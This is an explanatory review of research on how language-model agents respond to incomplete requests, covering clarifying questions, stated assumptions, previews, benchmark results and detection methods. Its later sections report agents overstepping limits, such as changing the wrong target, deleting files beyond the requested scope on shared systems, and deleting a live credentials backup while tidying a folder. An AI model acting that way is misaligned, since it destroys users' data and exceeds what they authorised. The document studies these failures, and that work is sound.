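# How language-model agents handle incomplete requests: clarifying questions, plans and drafts

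## What an instruction can leave open

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a file system. People instruct agents in ordinary language and leave things out, sometimes because they forget and sometimes because they do not yet know what they want. With a chatbot, this usually does little damage because the user can read a poor answer and try again. But agents can send emails, move money and change files, and She, Liang and Kang (2026) warn in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* that users may not notice right away when such an action rests on a wrong guess about what they meant.

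Suppose a sales manager types, "Summarise last quarter's sales for the board." The firm's fiscal year starts in February, so "last quarter" could mean the fiscal quarter or the calendar quarter. The manager has not said how long the summary should be. The manager also does not know yet what tone will suit the board, which has several new members and will be reading about a weak quarter.

Omissions like these occur in real use. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. For conversations in which the researcher reworded the question after getting an answer, they compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information that the first lacked. The researchers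 had most often left out the scope of the question, such as a period or a population (45% of the 176), then the precise technical term (37%), then preferences about the answer, such as its format (33%). These figures cannot show how often requests in general are incomplete, because they come from only three people and only conversations in which a question was reworded. They also don't show why a researcher added something. Somebody who adds "since 2020" after reading a report may have forgotten to say it earlier, or may have realised only on seeing the report that the older studies were no use.

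### Competing readings, missing facts and unformed intents

The words "last quarter" have two plausible readings, and each leads to a complete summary with different figures. The instruction doesn't give a length, but the manager could supply one in two words ("one page") if the agent asked. The tone is harder to settle because the manager has an unformed intent, a preference that takes shape only when they see options or results, so they cannot state it yet. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, point out that asking such a user what kind of tone they want does not produce a useful answer.

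This matters for how one reads the experiments. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, delete details from tasks that agents can already make headway on, and then let the agent put questions to a simulated user, a language model that plays the user and answers from the full original specification, which the agent cannot see. Such a user always knows the answer. A test of this design can contain the manager's missing page limit. It cannot contain the manager's uncertainty about tone, so a good score on it is weak evidence about unformed intents. (Kim and colleagues built a different simulated user, whose preferences take shape during the conversation.)

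Researchers use the term "underspecified" differently. Pu and colleagues reserve it for requests with a missing fact and treat "ambiguous" requests separately, as does *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026). The wider usage of She and colleagues suits agents better, since an agent has to choose an action whichever kind of gap it faces. In this usage, a request is underspecified if it and the available context together do not settle which action the user wants. An underspecified request is ambiguous if its wording has two or more plausible readings.

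*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* argues that a missing fact is harder to notice than a double meaning, because competing readings are there in the wording, whereas a missing fact leaves no trace and a model can fill it in without anyone noticing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to confirm this in *AM-Bench*. They ran 48 tasks in complete, ambiguous and incomplete versions, with five models and four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), and missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. But when Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail entirely sometimes let them see that something was missing.

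The two findings probably agree more than they seem to. Nobody answered the agents' questions in Huang and colleagues' runs, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask still failed to finish. When the researchers estimated how much full answers would have helped, the disadvantage of missing information shrank where context was missing and reversed where part of the goal was missing.

Gaps also differ in what they are about. Huang and colleagues distinguish the goal (what the user wants produced), the context (which inputs and systems to use) and the constraints (what the agent may and may not do). Constraints are easy to forget because they are not part of the product. For example, the manager has not said whether the agent may email the summary to board members itself, or open the folder that holds each salesperson's pay. In *AM-Bench*, unclear or missing constraints lowered task completion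 by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the intended rules by 73 points. Part of the drop in compliance occurred because the test held agents to rules that nobody had told them. Still, a user who looked only at the finished work would often have seen nothing wrong.

### The same words can be complete for a colleague

A colleague who has prepared the last eight board papers knows that the firm reports by fiscal quarter and that the board gets one page, so for her the manager's sentence is nearly complete. An agent that starts with an empty folder gets the same sentence and cannot work out either fact from it.

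She and her colleagues build this into their definition. They treat ambiguity as a property of language, so "last quarter" has two senses in any office. A request that uses the phrase is underspecified if nothing else in the situation shows which sense is meant. In their formal definition, the context consists of the user's query, the documentation of the available tools, and the history of tool calls so far with their outputs. They allow for additions such as long-term memory or retrieved documents. If an old board paper could show which quarter is meant but the agent has not opened it, the paper is not yet in the history and the request is underspecified. That may change once the agent reads the paper.

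Nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a request is underspecified, which makes test cases awkward to build. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, a sales report, the complete version names the authoritative source of the figures, the ambiguous version refers only to available sources, and the version with missing context omits the guidance on sources and the details of how to submit the report. A tool's name or an error message could easily reveal the deleted detail, so their procedure calls for comparing the tools' names, descriptions and outputs, as well as the requests, to check what an agent could still find out.

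### Five ways to respond

Huang and colleagues list three things an agent can do about a gap: seek the information, ask for clarification, or proceed on an interpretation. The last needs to be split into three, making five responses in all, because it matters a great deal whether the user sees the interpretation.

| Response | Which quarter? (two readings) | How long? (missing fact) | What tone? (unformed intent) |
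|---|---|---|---|
| Look the answer up | Yes, if a record settles it | Yes, if a record settles it | No, though old papers narrow the choice |
| Ask | Yes | Yes | Rarely, unless the question comes with samples |
| State an assumption and proceed | Yes, if the user reads it in time | Yes, if the user reads it in time | Hardly |
| Show a preview | Yes, if the preview gives the dates | Yes | Yes |
| Guess silently | No | No | No |

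For the quarter and the length, the obvious first step is to look them up, which takes no effort from the user. Past board papers may indicate both. They can't show what tone the user wants, because the user hasn't decided yet, but they do show what earlier boards were used to.

An agent asks a clarifying question to find out what the user wants. "Fiscal or calendar quarter?" is a good one because the manager can answer it at once. A question about length works too. A question about tone works only if the agent attaches something for the manager to react to, such as two opening paragraphs, which turns the question into a preview.

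A stated assumption is a guess that the agent announces before or while acting on it, so that the user can correct it. For example, the agent might write, "I have taken last quarter to mean the fiscal quarter, May to July." The manager doesn't need to reply if the guess is right, but has to read the line before the summary reaches the board to catch a wrong one. The method helps little with tone, because "I have assumed a formal tone" means almost nothing until the manager sees the text.

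A preview is a plan, draft, mock-up or set of options that the agent shows so that the user can correct it before the work is finished or takes effect. It is the only response in the table that can deal with all three gaps, but it takes the most effort, since the agent must produce something and the manager must study it. A preview can also leave a mistake hidden, as when a draft gives total sales without dates and so does not reveal that the agent chose the wrong quarter.

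An agent that guesses without telling the manager leaves the ambiguity unresolved. The guess is often right, but when it is wrong, nothing prompts the manager to correct it.

Agents can combine these approaches. A sensible agent might find the fiscal calendar in the shared folder, write one page and mention that it assumed that length, and offer the first paragraph in two tones.

With a permission prompt, an agent asks the user to approve a single action, such as running a command or opening the sales database. A manager who clicks "allow" lets the agent read some data but doesn't tell it which quarter to summarise. Approving a plan is different because the plan shows how the agent has understood the whole request.

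Some requests still look complete after a detail has been left out. If the manager wanted only European sales but forgot to say so, the agent receives a valid request for all sales. Pu and colleagues found the same problem when they deleted details from working tasks. For example, a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 becomes, without the ages, a valid request to find all users. They filtered out such cases, which is fair to the agents, but real users also leave out details in this way. An agent won't ask about a gap it doesn't detect, but a line saying "this covers all regions", or a draft that includes Asia, gives the manager a chance to catch the mistake.

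### Requirements that appear during the work

Software engineers faced the manager's problem with tone long before language models existed. *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* (Boehm, 1988) gives the classic account of users who cannot describe the system they need and promise only, "I'll know it when I see it." Development standards of the time required complete written requirements before design began. Boehm observed that this had pushed many projects to write elaborate specifications for poorly understood user interfaces, and then large quantities of unusable code. He thought it better to give such users a small working version early and let their experience with it guide the next one. He also saw a risk in this approach, since software that grows without a plan tends to become tangled.

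Boehm (2000), in *Spiral Development*, describes a case from the early 1980s in which users were asked what they needed and gave a clear answer that a prototype later showed to be wrong. The engineering company TRW was to build an information system for a large government organisation. The contract required a response time of under one second, largely because of user surveys. The architects then found that this would bring the cost to nearly $100 million. The customer and TRW built a prototype and found that a response time of four seconds would satisfy users 90 percent of the time. A four-second system cost $30 million.

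An emergent requirement becomes known only during the task or after the user has seen a result. Mountain Goat Software's *Agile Requirements Gathering* distinguishes it from a requirement that somebody overlooked, as when a shopper sees orange juice on the shelf and remembers that it should have been on the list. Nobody could have found an emergent requirement by thinking harder at the start. Such requirements tend to emerge when a team demonstrates its work and a user says what would make it really good.

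Some emergent requirements come from unformed intents. The manager may realize only after reading a reassuring draft that the board should get the bad news first. Others come from the work itself. The agent may find in the ledger that the firm sold a division in the middle of the quarter, and somebody must then decide whether to count that division's sales. The manager may have a firm view on that but had no reason to mention it. So an emergent requirement doesn't always call for a preview, since an ordinary question is enough here once the agent has found the sold division.

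### When every reading will do

The definitions are hard to apply when a request has several readings and all of them lead to an acceptable result. "Summarise" could mean a page of prose or a few slides. Suppose the board accepts either and the manager has no preference. The two files would be quite different, but the context gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Under the formal test from She and colleagues, an agent's proposed action passes only if no other, non-equivalent action is also admissible. An action is admissible if it serves the same subtask and its details can be traced to the context. Text that the agent is expected to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt, so the summary can be worded in many ways without failing the test. The choice between a document tool and a slide tool is not exempt, so the test, read literally, would require the agent to stop and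 check with the manager.

That strictness is easy to defend for a payment but seems wrong for the summary. The reason is the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning an answer before acting. If the agent thinks the fiscal reading of the quarter is 70% likely, and a summary of the wrong quarter is worthless, then acting on the best guess yields a good summary seven times in ten. Asking first yields one every time, so the answer is worth three tenths of a good summary. Either prose or slides would be fine, so an answer about the format is worth nothing. Any question takes some of the manager's time, so the agent should not ask about the format.

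The request is still ambiguous in this case, but there is no reason to resolve the ambiguity. Asking anyway would be over-asking, which means asking a question whose answer would not change the result enough to justify the interruption. Under-asking is failing to ask when the answer would change the result that much, as when the agent picks a quarter at random and no record shows which one the user meant. The harmless case also differs from what Pu and colleagues call a benign gap, where one answer is right and agents reliably infer it.

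In practice, an agent can misjudge what someone else will find acceptable. It might reason that either fiscal or calendar figures will do because they differ by only two percent, without knowing that the board will compare the page with last year's fiscal report. When the agent is fairly sure but not certain, stating the assumption is an easy safeguard. In this example, the agent would only need to print the dates at the top of the page.

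## How often agents notice that a request is incomplete

An agent that takes "last quarter" to mean the calendar quarter, without noticing the other meaning, won't consider whether to ask a question, state its assumption or show a preview. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how often agents overlook missing information by giving them incomplete requests without telling them that anything was missing.

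It is hard to tell whether an agent has noticed that a request is incomplete, because researchers see only how it responds, such as by asking a question, stating an assumption or stopping. An agent that notices the gap but guesses anyway may look the same as one that missed it. An agent may also ask questions whether or not anything is missing, so a question alone doesn't show that it noticed a gap. A good test therefore compares incomplete requests with complete ones, but not every study reports both.

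### Coding agents mostly carry on

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does report both. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from 12 Python projects. Human reviewers had judged these issues complete enough to solve, and each comes with tests that check the solution. GPT-4o rewrote every issue as a summary that kept the technical terms but dropped most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. Six models from 2024 and 2025 then worked on the issues in OpenHands, an open-source harness for coding agents.

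When the instructions did not mention questions, the models almost never asked one, even when the summary left out a great deal. They may have noticed the gaps anyway, since they had no sign that anybody was there to answer. In a second experiment, the researchers gave each agent either the complete issue or the summary, chosen at random, and let it ask questions. In the mildest version, they told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strongest, that asking was critical to success. The table gives the share of issues on which each model asked something within its first three turns.

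| Model | Summary, mild wording | Complete issue, mild wording | Summary, strong wording | Complete issue, strong wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that notices gaps should ask about the summaries but not about the complete issues. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, making the right choice 74% of the time with the mild wording and 89% with the strong wording. A model that never asks would score 50%.

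With the strong wording, Llama 3.1 asked about 94% of the summaries, more than any other model, but it also asked about 93% of the complete issues. Whether it asked therefore had almost nothing to do with whether information was missing. The complete issues matter because, on the summaries alone, Llama 3.1 would look like the best of the six models.

The wording of the instructions greatly changed the results. The more the researchers encouraged Deepseek-v2 to ask questions, the less it asked. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although its coding ability was close to Claude Sonnet 4's. An instruction such as "ask if anything is unclear" may therefore have different effects on different models.

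This test was easy in one respect. The summaries were short and general, while the complete issues were long and full of code, so an agent could tell them apart by their style. An agent has far fewer clues when a user writes a detailed page but forgets one crucial fact. Claude Sonnet 4's 89% is therefore little evidence of how well it would notice that kind of omission.

### Search agents and a hint about ambiguity

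Newer models still seem to have this problem. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 211 research questions that take several searches to answer. Most of the material is in Chinese. The researchers started with questions that had one verifiable answer, then made some of the clues vaguer. For example, a clue that had pointed to one film might now fit several films by the same director. The resulting benchmark, DiscoBench, has 463 of these ambiguous points, with one to three in each question. At each point, the agent could search, answer or ask a simulated user, who had a clue that would resolve the ambiguity.

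When the models were given no hint that the questions might be ambiguous, the best, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of them correctly, and the weakest, Qwen3.6-Max, answered 12.3%. Much of this failure comes from the ambiguity rather than the difficulty of searching. When Tao and colleagues gave five of the models unambiguous questions, Doubao's accuracy rose to 71.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 40.8% to 81.0%.

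The agents asked few questions. Doubao asked the most, with 0.84 per task, although a task contained 2.2 ambiguous points on average. (An agent that goes wrong at the first point may never reach the second, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.)

In a second run, the researchers warned the agents about possible ambiguity and encouraged them to ask questions. On average, the agents noticed more gaps but did not get much better at the whole task. The researchers measured noticing with the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of an agent's questions that were needed and well aimed, and *R* is the share of ambiguous points that it caught. The score is high only if both are high. Across the ten models with usable results in both runs, average F1 rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, while average accuracy on the whole task rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose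 the most, to 53.1%, the highest of any model given the warning. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%, even though it got past more of the intermediate steps.

De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *ProactiveBench*, tested 22 models that work with images as well as text, and found that hints helped even less, bringing only marginal gains. Their tasks, adapted from seven existing datasets, include partly hidden objects, where a person would ask someone to move the obstruction. The models generally did not ask for this kind of help, and more capable models were no more likely to do so.

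Some gaps are easier to notice than others. In DiscoBench, agents were often quicker to react when the question contained a false statement, probably because the search results contradicted it. They had more trouble when several people or things fitted the description, or when the question asked for "the best" of something without giving a standard. In those cases, nothing the agent finds later conflicts with the first plausible candidate. The sales manager's request is similar, because an agent that adds up the calendar quarter from the ledger will get a plausible total and no error message.

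### Noticing, asking and using the answer

An agent that notices a gap can still ask a poor question or make little use of a good answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured noticing gaps, asking questions and using answers separately. To measure the last two, they required every model to question the simulated user, including models that never asked by choice.

Qwen 3 Coder, which had asked no questions when it was free to choose, was good at getting information. The researchers converted each summary, with and without the user's answers, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A larger distance between the two lists indicates more new information. Qwen scored 0.179, the highest of the six models, with an average of 6.02 questions per issue. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 with only 4.03 questions, because it read the code first and asked about what it could not find there. Llama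 3.1 asked 2.61 questions, mostly vague ones, and scored 0.101. The measure is crude because it counts every new detail equally, whether or not the solution depends on it.

Tao and colleagues found the same split between noticing and asking. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 94.7% of its questions were accurate and 89.5% got it past the ambiguous point, though these percentages rest on few cases. MiniMax-M2.7 asked 0.61 questions per task, and only 60.7% of them got it past that point.

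All six models in Ambig-SWE solved significantly more issues when they could question the user than when they had only the summary, with a relative gain of up to 74%. They still solved significantly fewer than when they had the complete issue from the start. When they could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on complete issues, the two older Claude models up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%.

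Only part of this shortfall comes from missing information that the agent never asked for. When Qwen 3 Coder asked which files needed changing and the user told it, it often searched the code again and found the same files. It solved a slightly smaller share of these issues than of the others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues on which it had obtained file locations and 38% of the rest. The agents decided when to ask for locations, so differences between the issues may explain part of both gaps.

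The separate results are more useful for improving an agent than the final success rate. Qwen 3 Coder mainly needs to start asking questions, while Llama 3.1 needs to stop asking about everything and make its questions more specific.

### Searching again instead of asking

When an agent finds several candidates that fit a request, it can ask for clarification, guess immediately, or keep searching in the hope that one will stand out. Tao and colleagues classified the behaviour of nine models at 146 ambiguous points and counted how often each kind of behaviour led to the right answer.

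| What the agent did | Average share of points passed |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed directly | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

Asking after a search worked best for every model, with pass rates between 83.7% and 98.6%. Eight of the nine models did slightly worse after repeated searching than after a quick guess. Tao and colleagues think that an agent that keeps searching has often already noticed several candidates but doesn't ask which one is right.

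That may be right, but the agents chose what to do at each point, so the comparison is not an experiment. They probably guessed quickly when one candidate looked obvious and kept searching when the choice was hard. This could easily explain a gap of less than five points between quick guesses and guesses after a long search, especially as some of the single-model averages are based on fewer than 30 cases.

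The advantage of asking is almost forty points, which is harder to explain this way. But the benchmark's design guarantees some of that advantage. The researchers wrote each of the user's clues to separate the right candidate from the others, and they kept only ambiguous points that a single clue could settle. So the 93.4% applies when the user has exactly the fact the agent needs.

The result still usefully qualifies the advice that an agent should look things up before it asks. If the sales manager's shared folder contains one board paper by fiscal quarter and one by calendar quarter, rereading them won't reveal which kind of quarter the manager means.

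### Well-sourced reports on the wrong question

Deep research agents seldom mention doubts about a request, though their long reports leave plenty of room for them. After studying how researchers reword their questions, Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three existing benchmarks. They removed the scope, replaced technical terms with generic ones, removed preferences about the answer, or did all three. Three agents then answered the questions without being told that anything was missing. GPT-5.4 mini sorted the responses into those that asked the user something, those that stated an assumption and went ahead, and those that showed no awareness of a gap. On a sample of 192 responses, its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of human readers.

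The table gives the results for questions from which the researchers had removed everything they could. Each range covers the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

When only the scope was missing, the agents asked a clarifying question in at most 1.7% of responses on any benchmark, and between 57.1% and 97.4% of responses showed no awareness of the gap. This is discouraging because scope was also what the researchers in the earlier part of the study had most often left out.

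Wen and colleagues do not report how often the agents asked for clarification when the question was complete, so we can't tell how many of GPT-5.4's clarifying questions were prompted by the gap and how many it would have asked anyway. The low shares for the other two agents are easier to interpret, because an agent that almost never asks can't often be noticing a gap and acting on it.

On ResearchQA, one of the benchmarks, the agents' scores for meeting the original need fell by 60% to 65% when the researchers took out all the removable information. Citation accuracy did not change significantly in the two agents and two benchmarks where the researchers could measure it, so checking the references would not have revealed the problem. One of the original questions was about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy with inhaled tranexamic acid. Without the mention of the operation, DR Tulu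 wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Leaving out a detail does not always lower an agent's score. When the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about an eczema treatment, the same agent still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score, so asking about severity would have been unnecessary.

In three of the four kinds of omission, responses that stated an assumption lost more quality than responses that showed no awareness that anything was missing. This doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse, because agents may notice mainly the large gaps, which are also the hardest for them to fill by guessing, as Wen and colleagues suggest. The scores also leave out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that a user can correct it, because no user was involved.

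### Wrong targets and excessive scope

An agent that misunderstands a request can do more harm by running commands than by writing a report, for example by deleting the wrong database. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on DevOps tasks, the routine work of building, releasing and running software. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool.

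Within a family, the files, the tools and the correct action stay the same, and only the wording of the instruction changes. The wording varies in how clearly it states the action, how uniquely it identifies the object, and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one. This gives 32 versions of each task and a total of 2,208 prompts. Five combinations of model and harness attempted them with permission prompts switched off. A program then compared the system before and after each run and checked the differences against a list of what the agent should and should not have changed.

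Ji and colleagues report in their abstract that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but those figures cover only the runs in which the agent took an action. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The lower range is the right one for estimating how often such requests lead to damage, and the higher range is the right one for estimating how far to trust an agent that has already acted.

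The researchers count two kinds of violation. In 13.1% to 31.8% of all runs, depending on the combination, the agent changed the wrong target, such as a branch the user didn't mean. In 24.9% to 44.4%, it exceeded the necessary scope, for example by using a command that also deleted things nobody had mentioned. The percentages can't be added together, because many runs involved both violations.

Vague targets did the most harm. When the agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing else in 67.9% of runs where the instruction named a unique object, but in only 8.6% of runs where the reference was vaguest. The share that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Yet the agents were not much more hesitant, acting in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest target compared with 70.9% of runs with a unique one. Vague targets do not explain all the errors, since 31.4% of the actions exceeded their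 scope even when the target was unique.

The agents also took almost no account of how much harm a mistake could do. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and in 64.0% of runs on shared or production systems, where a mistake affects other people and may be impossible to undo. A person unsure which server to restart would normally be more careful if customers were using one of them.

The combinations of model and harness differed widely in how often they asked questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked a question in 44.5% of all runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in the open-source harness OpenCode did so in 1.7%. DeepSeek-v4 also had the highest shares of fully correct runs (36.8%) and of violations (46.3%), mostly because it acted much more often than the others. It would rank first by completed tasks, but as in *AM-Bench*, a run that ended with a sensible question did not count as a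 success.

How often an agent asks depends on the harness as well as the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's harness, Codex, but in 10.5% in OpenCode. In OpenCode, it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run without asking. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool, though they did not test this.

### When the user leaves the limits unsaid

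Even a clear instruction with a clear target leaves most limits unsaid. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a folder doesn't normally tell it to keep the only copy of the company's passwords. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task like this, in which the folder holds two junk files, two project files and an old-looking backup of the credentials for a live database. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

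To measure the effect of stating the limits, the researchers wrote 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that one included a block of text called "Scope of consent". Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 took an out-of-scope action in none of the tasks with the block and in 17.1% of those without it. Removing the block also raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

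The direction of this effect is better established than its size. The researchers chose the 76 tasks by hand and describe the effect in them as an upper bound. When they also varied other features, such as the style of the request and the number of distracting files, removing the block raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 points. With MiniMax-M2.7, a repeat of the test without the block gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

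If a test tells an agent what it may touch, it no longer measures whether the agent can work out the limits for itself, although stating them seems fairer than marking the agent down for breaking limits it was never given. A low violation rate on such a test therefore doesn't show that the agent will behave as well for a user who didn't think to mention any limits.

Qu and colleagues then ran 500 tasks in four harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% of runs in OpenHands. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenHands stopping to ask before it continues. OpenHands still completed more of its tasks, 74.8% compared with 69.9% for Claude Code. The comparison leaves out OpenHands runs that exceeded the time limit, which may make OpenHands look somewhat better than it was.

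An agent can also misjudge whether the user wants any action. A user who asks why some code is slow may want it fixed or may only want an explanation. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a simulated user ask three coding models only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 was about twice as likely as the next model to do more than read files and answer.

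### Why researchers delete the details themselves

Nearly all these studies remove information from a complete task, mainly to establish cause and effect. If an agent solves the complete version of an issue but fails when given only a summary, the missing details are the likely explanation, because everything else stayed the same. The complete version also supplies the simulated user's answers.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose not to use real issues that human reviewers had marked as underspecified, because nobody had written correct, complete versions of those issues. If an agent had done better after asking about one, the researchers could not have told whether the answer had filled a real gap or helped in some other way.

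However, the real underspecified issues contained code, error messages, line numbers, steps for reproducing the problem and half-finished sentences more often than the researchers' summaries, which had details deliberately removed. A real user tends to paste in an error message and forget to say what should have happened instead. The error message gives the agent a place to start looking, so a test with bare summaries may exaggerate how much the agent needs to ask.

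Using well-known public issues can bias the results in the other direction. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details correctly from what it had learned in training, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that this raised its score on the summaries. That would make silent guessing look safer than it is when the model can't have learned the missing detail in training, such as which quarter the sales manager means.

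Wen and colleagues tested whether their shortened questions looked real. They applied their method to the final questions of the three researchers in their study and paired each result with the question the researcher had first typed. They then asked GPT-4o to pick out the artificial question in each pair. It was right 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another, slightly better than chance. This is good evidence that the wording is realistic, but weaker evidence that people forget the same details that the method removes.

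DiscoBench, like the benchmark from Pu and colleagues, excludes cases where the request still makes sense without the missing detail, because Tao and colleagues kept only the points where loosening a clue allowed several candidates.

The test setting can also affect results. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would at work, and an invented project with invented files is easy to recognise. Lim and Neo tried to avoid this by cutting off real coding sessions partway and having another model continue them in the role of the user. A judge, also a language model, then compared test sessions with real ones and chose the more realistic of each pair. It chose the test session 42% of the time when that session continued a real one, but only 29% of the time when the researchers had built the whole scenario from scratch. Real sessions from the same source won 43% of such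 comparisons, so the continued sessions were about as convincing as real work. This supports starting from real sessions, but it doesn't show whether a simulated user answers questions as a person would.

### Users who always know the answer

In *Ambig-SWE*, GPT-4o simulates the user. It is given the complete issue, answers only from that text, and says it doesn't have the information if the text doesn't contain it. It is also given the names of the files that need changing, which a person reporting a bug usually doesn't know. The simulated user in DiscoBench has a clue for every ambiguous point. Neither setup was designed to simulate users who lose interest, misunderstand a question or change their minds partway through.

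Vijayvargiya and colleagues write that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real users. They say they used it to supply the missing information in a controlled way, not to imitate real people. Tao and colleagues warn that their own simulated user may not capture how varied and unpredictable people's answers are.

The use of simulated users affects some results more than others. An agent decides whether to ask its first question before it sees any answer, so the low rates of asking hold even if the simulated user is unrealistic. But Claude Sonnet 4's recovery to 89% of its full performance and the 93.4% of ambiguous points that search agents passed after asking both depend on prompt and accurate answers. The benefits of asking are likely to be smaller with real users. Measuring the difference would require giving the same agents and tasks to people and to simulated users and comparing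 the results.

A tireless simulated user can also distort the comparison between agents. Deepseek-v2 often asked about implementation details that a person reporting a bug could not be expected to know. In the test, each such question used a turn, and the simulated user replied that the information was not available. A real user might have guessed, and the agent would then have built its solution on the guess. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions per issue, which did not make the simulated user less willing to answer, but a busy person might have answered the first two and ignored the rest.

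## How an agent can detect missing information

A researcher who deletes a detail from a request knows what is missing, but an agent has only the shortened request and whatever context it can find. Most detection methods therefore rely on the model's own output. They either have the model judge whether the request is complete or look for signs of doubt in its attempts to carry it out. Both approaches can miss a detail that the model never considers, such as the fiscal year, because its output will show no doubt about it.

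### Asking the model to rate the request

The simplest method is to have the model rate how incomplete the request is before it chooses an action. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 means that it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 means that critical details are missing. The model must also explain its score. For the sales summary, it should give a score of at least 0.5 and mention the two kinds of quarter in its explanation.

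Matsnev also prompts the model to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option. This should keep the score low for harmless choices, such as whether the board gets prose or slides.

A rating takes only one call to the model and works with commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden. But the same score can mean different things in different models. In one test, Matsnev had agents ask a question only when their score was 0.75 or higher. DeepSeek-v3.2 asked questions on 97.7% of the incomplete household tasks, and GPT-5.1 on 3.7%. When the threshold was lowered to 0.5, GPT-5.1's share rose to 48.4%. A developer would have to test the scale on each model before relying on it.

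Telling a model to ask when it is unsure can also fail. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such prompts either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

### Comparing several attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that attempts the same task several times may interpret it in several ways. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses this to detect unclear programming requests. It samples several programs for the same request and runs them on the same test inputs. If the outputs match, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. If they differ, it groups the programs by output, picks one from each group, and has the model write a question based on the differences.

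Reports are harder to compare than programs, because no two have the same wording. Somebody must decide which differences count. Suppose an agent writes ten versions of the sales summary and groups them by the dates they cover. Seven use the calendar quarter and three use the fiscal quarter. Entropy measures how evenly the samples are spread over the groups. If *p*ᵢ is the share of samples in group *i*, then

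*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits.

With two groups, entropy is 0 when all the samples agree and 1 bit, its maximum, when they split five to five. A value of 0.88 indicates strong disagreement, and the agent can tell from the dates what the samples disagree about. The agent could get much the same result with less computation by writing ten one-line interpretations instead of ten reports, though some differences might appear only in the finished work.

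The split shows how often this model chooses the calendar quarter. That may have little to do with how people at this firm use the phrase, so the split does not mean that the manager is 70% likely to want the calendar quarter.

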